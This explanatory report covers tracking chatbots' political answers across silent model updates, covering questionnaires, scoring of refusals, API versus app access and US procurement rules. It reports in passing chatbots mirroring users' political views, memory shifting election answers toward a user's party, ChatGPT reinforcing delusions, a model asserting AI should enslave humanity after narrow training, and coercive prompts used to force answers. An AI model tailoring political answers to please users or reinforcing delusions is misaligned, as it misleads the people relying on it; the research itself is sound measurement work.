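# Tracking Shifts in Chatbots' Political Answers Across Model Versions from the Outside

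## What is being tracked, and what can change behind a chatbot's name

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answer political questions every day, and the companies that run them often change them. To find out whether a chatbot's political answers have changed, researchers ask it the same questions after each release, every week or every day, and compare the results. They track its stance, which is the position an answer takes on a contested political question. Refusing to answer and setting out both sides also count as stances. Most of this work is outside (or black-box) monitoring, which means judging a system only by its answers, without access to its weights, training data or internal activity.

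In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 a survey question about the future standing of the United States in the world. The March version chose the answer that the country would become less important. The June version made no prediction and replied, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". A ChatGPT user would have seen the name GPT-4 both times. OpenAI might have trained the model further, rewritten its standing instructions, or put a filter in front of the answer. Outsiders could not tell which from the two replies, and they could not see when or how OpenAI updated its models.

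### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is a language model combined with many other components, nearly all of which can affect a political answer.

The bottom layer is the weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into an output. A developer sets them by training the model to predict text from a very large collection. A new release usually brings new weights, but a provider can also put new weights behind an old name. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) may have recorded a case of this. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev used the ordinary consumer interfaces to ask five chatbot configurations, twice a day, to score 40 actions of US presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. On six of those days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of the usual January. On the same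 days, its comments were longer and it rated the reforms as less contested. Vasilyev suspects that a different model or configuration was running under the same name, but acknowledges that a model's report about itself is weak evidence of which model it is.

Later training uses examples and ratings of good answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant. It also changes the weights, but is worth treating separately because developers use it to shape tone, refusals and expressed opinions. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without this training and found that the ones trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left. Such an effect may arise without anyone intending it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews experiments in which training on one narrow subject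 altered behaviour on unrelated ones. In one, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then asserted that AI should enslave humanity. Those experiments concerned safety rather than politics, so extending their results to political answers is an inference, but they are a good reason not to assume that every political shift was intended.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before every user's message. An employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model, and the new wording then applies to every conversation. xAI has changed Grok's answers this way more than once. Some providers publish their system prompts, but a published prompt may not explain a change in answers. Anthropic has published only one version of its prompt for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, yet Vasilyev found the model markedly more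 neutral than usual on five days in mid-September and does not know why. The share of presidential actions that it scored at zero, normally 2.5% or less, rose to 8% at one effort setting and 14% at the other.

One name can also stand for several models. In a step called routing, the provider's software decides which model handles a question and how much it reasons first. The amount of reasoning can affect answers even when the model is the same. Kaplan trained a small open model on harmful medical advice and found that the damage was plain in its answers with reasoning switched off but barely showed with it on. A provider can also change the whole product. On 27 September 2026, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface, and the main visible sign was a renamed option. Mistral had documented which family of models ran the old mode, but it does not state what runs the new one. From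 that day, the scores became milder and the model's stated confidence fell by about one point on a five-point scale.

Web search adds recent pages to the model's input, so answers about a sitting politician can change with the news even if the provider changes nothing. Filters are separate programs that block or replace a question or an answer. Between March and June 2023, the share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, but they could not check this from outside.

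Memory carries details from a user's earlier conversations into new ones. This can affect political answers because some chatbots adapt to the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested whether a user's side on abortion affected the answer to a later question about gun control in the same conversation. Of the systems studied, only Grok gave gun answers that mirrored the user's position on abortion. A chatbot with memory could carry that sort of cue from one week's test into the next.

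The provider can change any of these parts without notice. An outsider can keep memory from affecting the answers by opening a new temporary chat each time, as Vasilyev did, and can sometimes switch search off. Users of a consumer app can't control the other parts.

### Dated versions, floating names and silent updates

Access through an API, the interface by which other software sends questions to a model, gives a monitor somewhat more control. Providers often offer a dated version through the API, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, whose identifier refers to a fixed set of weights. The plain gpt-4o is a floating name, which OpenAI can point at new weights without changing it. Two studies of "gpt-4o" may therefore have tested different models. Kaplan cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful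 to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

A silent update is a change to a deployed system that its provider does not announce, so outsiders have to infer it from the answers. *ChatLog* (2023), an early project that tested ChatGPT monthly on standard language tasks, found that the results changed in steps. The score on a reading-comprehension test fell from 58.07% in March 2023 to 48.20% in April. Results then changed less until another step between June and July. New versions were the obvious explanation, but this remained an inference.

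Researchers also have to turn the answers into scores. When there are thousands of free-text answers, they often use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's answers, for example from left to right. Kaplan argues that the judge's blind spots and biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, unless the whole change falls inside a blind spot. Researchers who access their judge through a floating name cannot be sure that they stay the same, because the model behind that name may change.

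### From single questionnaires to repeated testing

Tracking chatbots' political answers grew out of one-off studies. In 2023 and 2024 several researchers, among them Hartmann, Motoki, Rozado and Rutinowski, gave ChatGPT political questionnaires and reported answers left of centre. Researchers in this field often used the Political Compass Test, a popular web quiz that Faulborn and colleagues later found exaggerates the bias of some models, including GPT-3.5. Faulborn and colleagues also complained that much of the research used closed models whose changes go undocumented. A questionnaire given to such a model records its answers on one date, and nobody can later identify exactly which system produced them.

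Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried the March 2023 and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's API. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to a low 0.1. One of their eight tasks tested opinions, using the 1,506 multiple-choice questions of OpinionQA, a dataset drawn from public opinion polls, with an added instruction to pick the best single option. They measured how often each version answered and how often the two versions of the same model gave different answers to the same question.

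GPT-4's response rate fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. GPT-3.5 still answered almost every question, but 27% of its opinions changed. To see how much of this was chance, Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 version twice and compared the answers. They differed on 2.8% of the questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, both well below 27%. Kaplan describes these two rates as the closest published counterpart of a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to show how much apparent change is noise.

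The 27% figure is of limited use for tracking political shifts because it counts answers that changed without showing whether they moved left or right. GPT-4 also refused many more questions in June than in March. It answered roughly 1,470 in March and about 330 in June, so an average left–right score for each month would have compared two very different sets of questions.

The study found that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, which does not prove that the model had lost ability. Between March and June, its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, which made the programs fail. Once Chen and colleagues stripped the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed, against 52% in March. On the number task, the June version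 labelled almost every number composite, which was bound to score about 50% because half of the numbers were prime. Its average reply had shrunk from 638 characters to about four, so it was no longer writing out the steps that had helped it in March. The test does not show whether it could still do the arithmetic.

The same caution applies to opinions. A version that starts declining survey questions has changed its stance, in the sense used here, but a differently worded prompt might still get the same left- or right-leaning answers as before.

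OpenAI has since replaced both models many times, so the study's lasting contribution is its method, which later researchers applied to long runs of ChatGPT releases and to rival chatbots.

### Owners, governments and the demand for neutrality

The question matters more in practice now than it did in 2023. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, has said he wants an alternative to chatbots he regards as "woke", so users have reason to ask whether his views influence Grok's answers. Governments have also taken positions on the issue.

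On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be nonpartisan tools, and developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

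The White House budget office set the working rules in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies must write both principles into new contracts for language models and update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026. The memo exempts national security systems and lapses in December 2027 unless the office decides otherwise. Vendors must supply a usage policy, summary documentation of the model, guidance for users and a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles. Agencies that want more may ask about system prompts, filters, fine-tuning and the vendor's own bias tests, which include many of the components described above. Vought advised agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights where they can. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticised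 the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms are reasons to want measurements from someone other than the vendor.

In October 2026 the memo remains in force, but agencies have implemented it differently. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, published drafts of a contract clause in March and June 2026 and the final version on 28 September. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the final text replaces the "unbiased AI principles" with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect on 19 October. The clause still reserves the government's right to evaluate models for "unsolicited ideological content". Will (2026),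 in *‘Hallelujah’*, quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, who did not know exactly what that phrase means.

The Pentagon followed the order more closely. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a 20 October memo that calls compliance mandatory and supplies template language for enforcing the principles. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors get 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparently non-compliant output. An official who sends such a notice will often have only some answers and whatever documents the vendor has provided, which is little more than an outside monitor has.

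### Shift, cause and intent

The order forbids judgments that developers *intentionally* encode, and a chatbot's answer does not show what its developers intended. Anyone who claims, as an accusation, that a chatbot has "moved right" or "moved left" has to address three separate questions.

Whether the answers shifted is a matter of measurement. The difference between two rounds has to exceed what an unchanged model produces by chance, and the questions have to be broad enough to support a claim about politics in general.

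Attribution means finding out what caused a shift in a chatbot's answers. Possible causes include the weights, the system prompt, search results, events in the world and the monitor's own actions. Vasilyev reshuffled the list of items each day but used the same order for both of that day's runs. Answers differed more between consecutive days than within the same day, by 0.08 to 0.20 points on a scale from −5 to +5, most likely because of the reshuffling. A careless reader could have mistaken this difference for daily political drift.

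A shift in a chatbot's political answers may come from covert tuning, which is an undisclosed adjustment by the owner or developer, or it may be a side effect of training for some other purpose. The answers may look the same in both cases. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* put the same political conversations to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening test question. By July, both the kinds of user who got a position from Grok and the content of its answers had changed. The paper claims only that Grok's behaviour changed between releases, and its data do not show why.

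## Choosing the questions and scoring the answers

A monitor has to choose the questions before the first round of testing, because changing them later breaks the comparison with earlier answers. Most researchers have borrowed questionnaires written for human respondents. The choice of questionnaire matters because the same model can look strongly left-wing on one and only mildly so on another.

### The main instruments

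The Political Compass Test (PCT) has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website then places them on two axes from −10 to +10, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The organisation that runs the test regards left and right as essentially a measure of economics and claims that its profiles apply to all democracies.

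The test's website does not disclose how it converts answers into coordinates. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) worked out the scoring in *Navigating the digital spectrum* by submitting 372 sets of random answers to the website and fitting a linear model to the results. The model almost perfectly predicted the coordinates of answer sets that were not used to fit it. In this model, 18 propositions affect the economic axis, 43 affect the social axis, and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the result by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social answer. A one-point jump on the economic axis may therefore come from a changed answer to a single proposition.

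A voting-advice questionnaire compares a person's answers with the positions of real parties. Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which the Federal Agency for Civic Education publishes before major elections, had 38 statements for the 2025 federal election. Users agree, disagree or choose neutral, and receive a percentage match with each party. Kurtulus and Kruspe put each statement to ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek 100 times in German and 100 times in English in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*. In English, ChatGPT matched the Greens on 58% of the statements and the right-wing populist AfD on 11%. Party matches are easier to interpret than compass coordinates, but they are hard to compare across years because parties revise their positions and the statements change with each election.

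Questions from opinion surveys usually come with better documentation. Pew Research Center built a party scale from 12 questions in a 2012 survey, weighted each by how strongly it correlated with party identification, and put the centre at the average registered voter. A score on that scale therefore has a clear reference point, though it dates from 2012. The centre of the PCT has no such reference point, and Debevc and colleagues see no reason to assume that it matches average opinion in any present-day society.

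Few people talk to a chatbot in multiple-choice questions, so some researchers ask it to explain or write about a contested issue and then classify the text. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) uses 20 role-play scenarios, on topics such as unionising at work, that press the model over four stages to take a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) has models reply to real posts by politicians from 23 countries. Such answers are harder to score than multiple-choice ones because a person, a classifier or an AI judge has to decide what position each text expresses, and all three make mistakes.

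### The case against forced choice

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given the PCT to language models. Ten of the studies used prompts meant to make the model always pick one of the four options. To test the effect of this pressure, Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the propositions and options without telling them to choose. Three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth gave only one. Even the most compliant model, a small one from Mistral, didn't pick an option for about a quarter of the propositions. A GPT model's forced answer therefore showed which side it picked under pressure, when by default it would have picked neither.

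They then had GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model write freely, for example in a blog post or an opinion piece. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. Two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes on economic propositions were from left to right. The writing prompts still told the models to take a clear side, so the difference did not arise from letting them stay neutral.

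Small changes of wording had large effects too. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social one when asked how it "perceives" each proposition, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. This gap is wider than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the PCT's own chart for 2020. A monitor who reworded the prompt between two releases could report a large political shift in a model that had not changed. Wright, Arora and colleagues responded to this sensitivity in *LLM Tropes* by collecting 156,000 answers to the same 62 propositions.

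Faulborn and colleagues object to the PCT's propositions as well as its answer format. They found little documentation of how the propositions were developed and pretested. Some propositions are loaded, and others, such as one on whether astrology explains many things, are irrelevant to politics. They therefore compared the PCT with political items from the World Values Survey, which researchers have used for decades to measure social and political attitudes.

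The two sources gave them 89 statements. They prepared three versions of each: the original, a rewording, and a reversal that expressed the opposite political view. They combined every version with ten ways of opening the prompt, one of which was to add nothing, and ran each combination three times on 11 models, which produced 88,110 responses. For the statements on each side of politics, they counted the answers that agreed (A), disagreed (D) or were neutral (N), and calculated

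$$\text{Bias} = \frac{A - D}{A + D + N}$$

The final score is the bias towards right-wing statements minus the bias towards left-wing statements, divided by two. It runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A model that agreed with everything would score zero, because its agreement with the two sides would cancel out.

The two questionnaires ranked the models in a similar but far from identical order. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.6 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones. With 11 models there are 55 pairs, so the questionnaires put about 11 pairs in opposite order on the cultural scale and about eight on the economic one. Two answers from GPT-3.5 show how this can happen. It agreed with a PCT proposition that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support, which is scored as right-wing. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that the government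 should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for, which is scored as left-wing. Many people would agree with both, but a questionnaire that included only one would give a different picture of the model.

### Can a flawed but constant test still register change?

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the PCT, acknowledges that fixed answer options lose the detail of open reasoning but argues that they give a consistent basis for large-scale comparison. It also cites a 2024 study in which Rozado found that models leaned in the same direction on different political tests. Pew Research Center also defended the forced choices in its 2014 political quiz for the public, saying that questions together can capture nuance that individual questions miss. Some of Röttger and colleagues' own results fit this view. Both models they tested with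 ten paraphrases stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the compass, although their exact positions moved a long way.

The defence works better for tracking than for a single measurement. Suppose that a test gives a score M, which is the model's true lean T plus an error b. The difference between two versions is then

$$M_2 - M_1 = (T_2 - T_1) + (b_2 - b_1)$$

If the error is the same for both versions, it cancels out, as an AI judge's constant biases do, and the test measures the true change.

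However, the error often depends on the model as well as the test. In Faulborn and colleagues' comparison, the PCT exaggerated GPT-3.5's lean but not that of GPT-4, which was close to the centre. Anyone tracking ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the PCT alone would have overstated its move towards the centre.

Refusals are a common reason for the error to change. Röttger and colleagues tried four prompts of increasing force. In the strongest, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model did not choose. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers to at least 80.6% of the propositions under these prompts. The two GPT-4 versions gave few or none, and the newer one was especially resistant. A prompt that forces answers from one release may therefore fail on the next, so the two scores would be based on different sets of questions, as they would have been for GPT-4 in 2023.

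Changes in formatting can be harder to notice. In Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, a model that always picked the first option would score zero on the economic axis and 4.36 points away from zero on the social axis, regardless of what the propositions were. Random answers average out at the centre. The smallest model they tested, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre, and exactly half of its answers pointed left, as chance would predict. They concluded that its position reflected a weak response to the questions and was not evidence of moderate politics. A new release that mishandled the answer format could likewise appear to have become more centrist.

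Longer reasoning before an answer can also move the score. When Debevc and colleagues ran four Qwen 3 models in reasoning mode, their economic coordinate averaged 0.33 points further left than in ordinary chat mode. The two modes also used different recommended settings, so reasoning may not account for all the difference. A provider that made reasoning the default would still change the score, perhaps without intending any political effect.

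A monitor can catch many of these failures by recording how many valid answers each round produced and by asking every multiple-choice question with the options in both orders. If the results of either check change sharply between releases, the monitor should look for other explanations for a shift in the left–right score before treating it as political.

### Scoring position, refusal and equal treatment separately

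A single left–right score combines several things that can change independently. *Position* is the side an answer takes, if any. *Refusal and hedging* cover cases where the chatbot declines to answer, claims to have no opinion or sets out both sides. *Equal treatment* is whether a user who requests help making the right-wing case gets work as good as a user who requests help making the left-wing case. A chatbot might always decline to state a view and yet write a much better essay for one side. To detect that, a monitor needs pairs of requests that differ only in political direction, which developers also use in their own bias tests.

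Answers that pick no option also vary. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of these from their unforced test. The model stressed in 95% of them that it could not express an opinion, but only 6% were outright refusals. Another 63% argued both sides, and 22% argued for one side only. A program that searches for "agree" or "disagree" would discard these one-sided answers along with the refusals.

Khetan and Khetan score political values separately from commitment, which runs from 0 for a refusal or no stance to 5 for a strong stance backed by a promise to act. Their test of the AI judges is a good reason to separate the two. They wrote a deliberately balanced answer, and three judges gave it an average score of +15.5 on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left). If a right-leaning model began to give balanced answers, these judges could record a move past the centre to the left.

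The PCT proposition "The rich are too highly taxed" can show how the three scores work. Agreeing is the right-leaning answer and disagreeing the left-leaning one. Suppose that a monitor asks two versions of a chatbot for their opinion of it 100 times each, using ten phrasings ten times over, and gets these invented results:

| Answer | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees (left-leaning) | 70 | 42 |
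| Agrees (right-leaning) | 10 | 6 |
| Sets out both sides | 15 | 32 |
| Refuses | 5 | 20 |

The largest change from version A to version B is in the answers that take no side, which rose from 20 to 52. Left-leaning answers fell from 70 to 42 and right-leaning answers from 10 to 6, so the left-leaning share of the answers that take a side stayed at 87.5%. Someone who looked only at the left-leaning count could easily report a move to the right.

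The usual scoring methods would hide this. If refusals count as neutral, agreement minus disagreement as a share of all answers goes from −0.60 to −0.36, which looks like a move towards the centre. Kurtulus and Kruspe count a refusal as a mismatch with every party, so more refusals lower a chatbot's agreement with left and right alike. If a monitor using this rule sees agreement with all parties fall at once, they should check the refusals first. Kurtulus and Kruspe also code persistent refusals as −1 on a scale where 0 means disagree and 2 means agree. Anyone who uses this coding should leave the −1 out of the averages, or a refusal will count as an extreme form of disagreement.

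The model's lean may have changed even though the figure stayed at 87.5%. Version B may take a side only on certain phrasings, and those may be the ones that always drew left-leaning answers. The fairest comparison uses only the phrasings that both versions answered clearly, and reports how many there were. If there are few, the monitor can report that refusals rose but can conclude little about whether the model's position changed.

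To test for equal treatment, the monitor asks each version for 50 opinion pieces arguing that the rich pay too much tax and 50 arguing that they pay too little. Suppose both versions write all 100. Version A adds a warning about opposing views to 30 of the pieces arguing that the rich pay too much and to 10 of those arguing that they pay too little. Version B adds one to 30 of each. The gap falls from 40 percentage points to zero because the model now hedges more on the left-wing request. Compared with version A, version B gives an opinion less often, leans the same way when it does, and treats the two requests more alike. These results don't show that its own position has moved right.

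Warnings are one measure of equal treatment. The answers to the two requests can also differ in length, strength of argument and willingness to do the task, so a monitor should choose the measures before seeing the answers.

### Writing a question set that can last for years

The wording of each question should stay fixed, even when it begins to sound dated. By 2014, Pew had been asking many of the questions in its political quiz for 20 years, and it kept some wording that it might not have chosen if it were starting afresh. For a chatbot, the opening phrase, the answer options and the language of the prompt should also stay fixed. When Kurtulus and Kruspe switched from English to German, ChatGPT's match with the Greens rose from 58% to 84% and its match with the AfD from 11% to 26%. If a question contains a mistake, the monitor can add a corrected version as a new item and ask both for a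 while.

Each question also needs several paraphrases, which have to stay the same from round to round. Röttger and colleagues used ten prompt templates. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) used three paraphrases for each of 24 contested issues and added questions with the framing reversed, such as whether Russia was "justified" or "unjustified" in starting its 2022 campaign against Ukraine. The study also tried adding arguments and changing the language. The models kept the same stance across all of these methods in only 118 of 216 model-issue pairs. If one version's answers already change between paraphrases, a different answer from the next version is weak evidence of a shift.

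Reversed wording also protects against errors caused by a model's tendency to agree. In Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction, agreement moves the social coordinate in one direction on 31 propositions and in the other on only 12. A release that agreed with users more often would therefore shift on the social axis, whatever its politics. Using equal numbers of statements in each direction, or pairing every statement with a reversed version, largely removes this problem.

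A question set meant for repeated use should include both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, with results reported separately for each. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score and allow comparison with older studies, while open-ended questions produce answers closer to what users see. Osman and colleagues use five multiple-choice prompts and two open ones for every post. They accept the multiple-choice result only if at least four of the five answers agree and none takes the opposite side. They then compare it with the open answers and exclude any post on which the two methods conflict. This is reasonable for describing a model at one moment, but in repeated testing the excluded posts would change with every release, so scores would be based on different sets of questions. A monitor should instead keep every item and treat a rise in inconsistency as a finding.

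Mixed formats also limit what a monitor can claim. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, which apply only to the setting tested. If a shift appears in the multiple-choice answers but not in the essays, the monitor should report a shift only in the multiple-choice answers.

Some questions become outdated much faster than others. The PCT dates from 2001, and Debevc and colleagues know of no substantial revision since. Society may now agree on some of its issues, and it leaves out newer disputes. The Political Compass resists critics who it says want the test to follow "prevailing political winds". Keeping the test unchanged helps anyone who wants to repeat it over many years, but the scores then describe positions within an old framework. Questions about general matters such as tax, welfare and punishment last longer than questions that name a politician, a bill or a war, but they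 are more abstract than much of what people ask a chatbot. One solution is to keep a permanent core of general questions and score a group of current ones separately. The current group can include items like the politicians' posts that Osman and colleagues collected from 2023 to April 2026. The core should include some control questions, whose answers should not change with political events or political tuning. A few unpublished or rotating questions would make it harder for a developer to train a model on the test.

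Events will still make some items outdated. One Wahl-O-Mat statement for 2025 was that Germany should continue to support Ukraine with military aid. If the war ended, the statement would mean something different, and a new answer would not show that the model had changed. Before the first round, the monitor should write down what counts as outdated, who decides, and what happens to the item. A workable rule is to keep asking the question but remove it from the main score, and to recalculate all earlier rounds without it so that every score uses the same questions. If the monitor decides only after seeing the new answers, dropping one or two items may be enough to create or erase a shift in the score.

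## Getting access and recording which version answered

A fixed question set is useful only if monitors know which system answered it. They can query a dated version through the API, a floating name through the API, or the consumer app. Each option is closer than the last to what ordinary users see, but lets monitors hold less constant.

| Point of access | What stays the same | What the provider can still change | Match with what users see |
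|---|---|---|---|
| Dated version, API | The weights, plus any system prompt and settings the monitor supplies | Filters, routing and the software that runs the model | Weakest: the app's system prompt and memory are missing |
| Floating name, API | The name, plus whatever the monitor supplies | All of the above and the weights | Closer if the name follows the app's current model |
| Consumer app | The questions and the visible account settings | Everything else | Exact for the account tested, though other accounts may get different answers |

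### Dated versions

Some dated versions have no date in their names. Anthropic put dates in names such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 but stopped with the Claude 4.6 generation. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 still refers to one fixed set of weights, and any update gets a new identifier, so it counts as a dated version here. The name claude-sonnet-4-5 looks similar but is a floating name that points to the newest 4.5 release.

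OpenAI's recent names are harder to classify. A user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, gives a dated identifier for GPT-5.5 but none for the GPT-5.6 models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation for its most capable model, gives only the identifier gpt-6-astra and lists it under "snapshots and aliases", so it could be either. A monitor should treat such a name as floating unless OpenAI promises that the weights behind it will not change.

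A model's answers can change even when its weights do not. Anthropic warns that it can change its request router, safety classifiers and sampling software without changing the model's identifier, and that such an update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave differently. A rise in refusals on a dated version could therefore come from a new classifier. Monitors also have less control over randomness than they once did. Chen and colleagues could set a low temperature in 2023, but GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*.

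The main weakness of this route is that it can miss changes made in the app. Claude's apps begin every conversation with a system prompt that encourages Claude, among other things, to discuss topics factually and objectively. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to that prompt do not apply to the API, so Anthropic could rewrite its instructions on political topics for every app user and a monitor using the API would see no change. Adding the published prompt to API requests helps only partly, because for current models Anthropic publishes just one version, used in some chats with web search turned off.

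### Floating names

OpenAI offers a model name, chat-latest, that it updates to follow the model in ChatGPT. It introduced the name on 28 May 2026 and pointed it at new snapshots on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. A series of weekly tests that began in May would contain three possible breaks by mid-October, all under one name. OpenAI announced these changes, so researchers can at least check whether the answers shifted around those dates.

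The same kind of change can happen without a new product name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a 28 May update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API, that kept the name but made answers easier to read and less often too long. The announcement didn't mention politics, but a shorter answer may leave out a caveat or the opposing argument, which could change a political score.

The test that Kaplan cites, from *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger change under the same name. It examined whether ChatGPT encourages delusional and conspiratorial thinking, not its political stance, although a few of the conversations concern politically charged subjects such as vaccines and digital currencies.

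The test began with 14 opening messages. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. Graders checked each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back, and rated the strength of each from 1 to 3. Kirgis and colleagues ran the test in early October 2025 through the floating name gpt-5-chat-latest. They compared their results with mid-August results from Spiral-Bench, an existing benchmark that had used the same openings.

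Harmful behaviours outweighed helpful ones by about ten to one in August, but helpful behaviours led by a similar margin in October. GPT-4o scored about the same in both rounds, so a difference in procedure is unlikely to explain the reversal. An AI judge produced these scores. Human graders also found more helpful than harmful behaviour in October, but by a smaller margin, 5.05 to 1.95. The study does not show what OpenAI changed.

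### The consumer app

OpenAI said that gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to the version of GPT-5 then in use in ChatGPT. Kirgis and colleagues still got different results through the API than when research assistants typed the same kind of conversation into the app. GPT-4o scored 12.70 for harmful behaviour through the API and 7.40 in the app, while GPT-5 scored 1.95 and 2.26. Someone comparing the two releases would have measured a fall of 10.75 through the API but only 5.14 in the app.

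Whether prompts go through the API or the chatbot app can also reverse the direction of a change between versions. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts through both, within seconds of each other, for seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% against 93.9%). Across nine benchmarks, accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. Repeated answers also agreed more often through the API, in 96.9% of comparisons against 94.8% in the app, so a monitor using the app should expect more noise.

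Wang and colleagues then tried to make the API behave like the app by adding publicly circulated versions of the providers' system prompts. This brought the consistency of the API's answers close to the app's, but the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the temperature had no significant effect, and changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight tests. The researchers matched app and API models by their documented names and could not confirm that the weights were identical.

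None of these benchmarks measures political stance. The closest evidence from questionnaires is in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), which gave seven models psychological tests by both routes and found lower hostility scores through the API. These studies are a good reason not to describe an API result as a finding about "ChatGPT" or "Claude" without checking it in the app.

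Testing an app takes more time and care. Wang and colleagues opened a clean browser profile for each trial and a new chat for each question, switched memory off, and kept the network and subscription plan the same. To avoid overloading the services, they sent no more than 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, 2,000 answers would take 40 hours. Providers' terms of service may also restrict automated use of their websites.

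### What real accounts showed in November 2026

Clean accounts lack ordinary users' histories, so Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested ChatGPT in people's own accounts just before the US midterm elections. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, it recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent election questions from each account and saved the replies. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, voting advice and local election news.

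Every question was asked four times from each participant's account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side). The judges were given the four answers in random order and were not told which had used memory. Comparing the two answers produced under the same memory setting provides a null test within each account.

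Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than two answers given under the same setting. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. The shift was −0.11 for Democrats and +0.08 for Republicans, though the Republican figure was not statistically significant on its own. The extra difference was largest for local election news, at 0.24 standard deviations. For Democratic users, 56% of answers named the Republican candidate first without memory, compared with 48% with memory, a result that did not depend on the judges.

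Princeton CITP repeated the audit from 11 to 14 November, about a week after the vote, with 167 users from the same states. The effect of memory was similar, at 0.16 standard deviations. The pull towards the user's own party was 0.08, which fell just short of statistical significance. The voting advice changed much more:

| | Before the vote | After the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Voting-advice answers that named a better-matching candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |
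| Voting-advice answers that cited Democracy Works | 78% | None |
| Average length of voting-advice answers | 506 words | 377 words |

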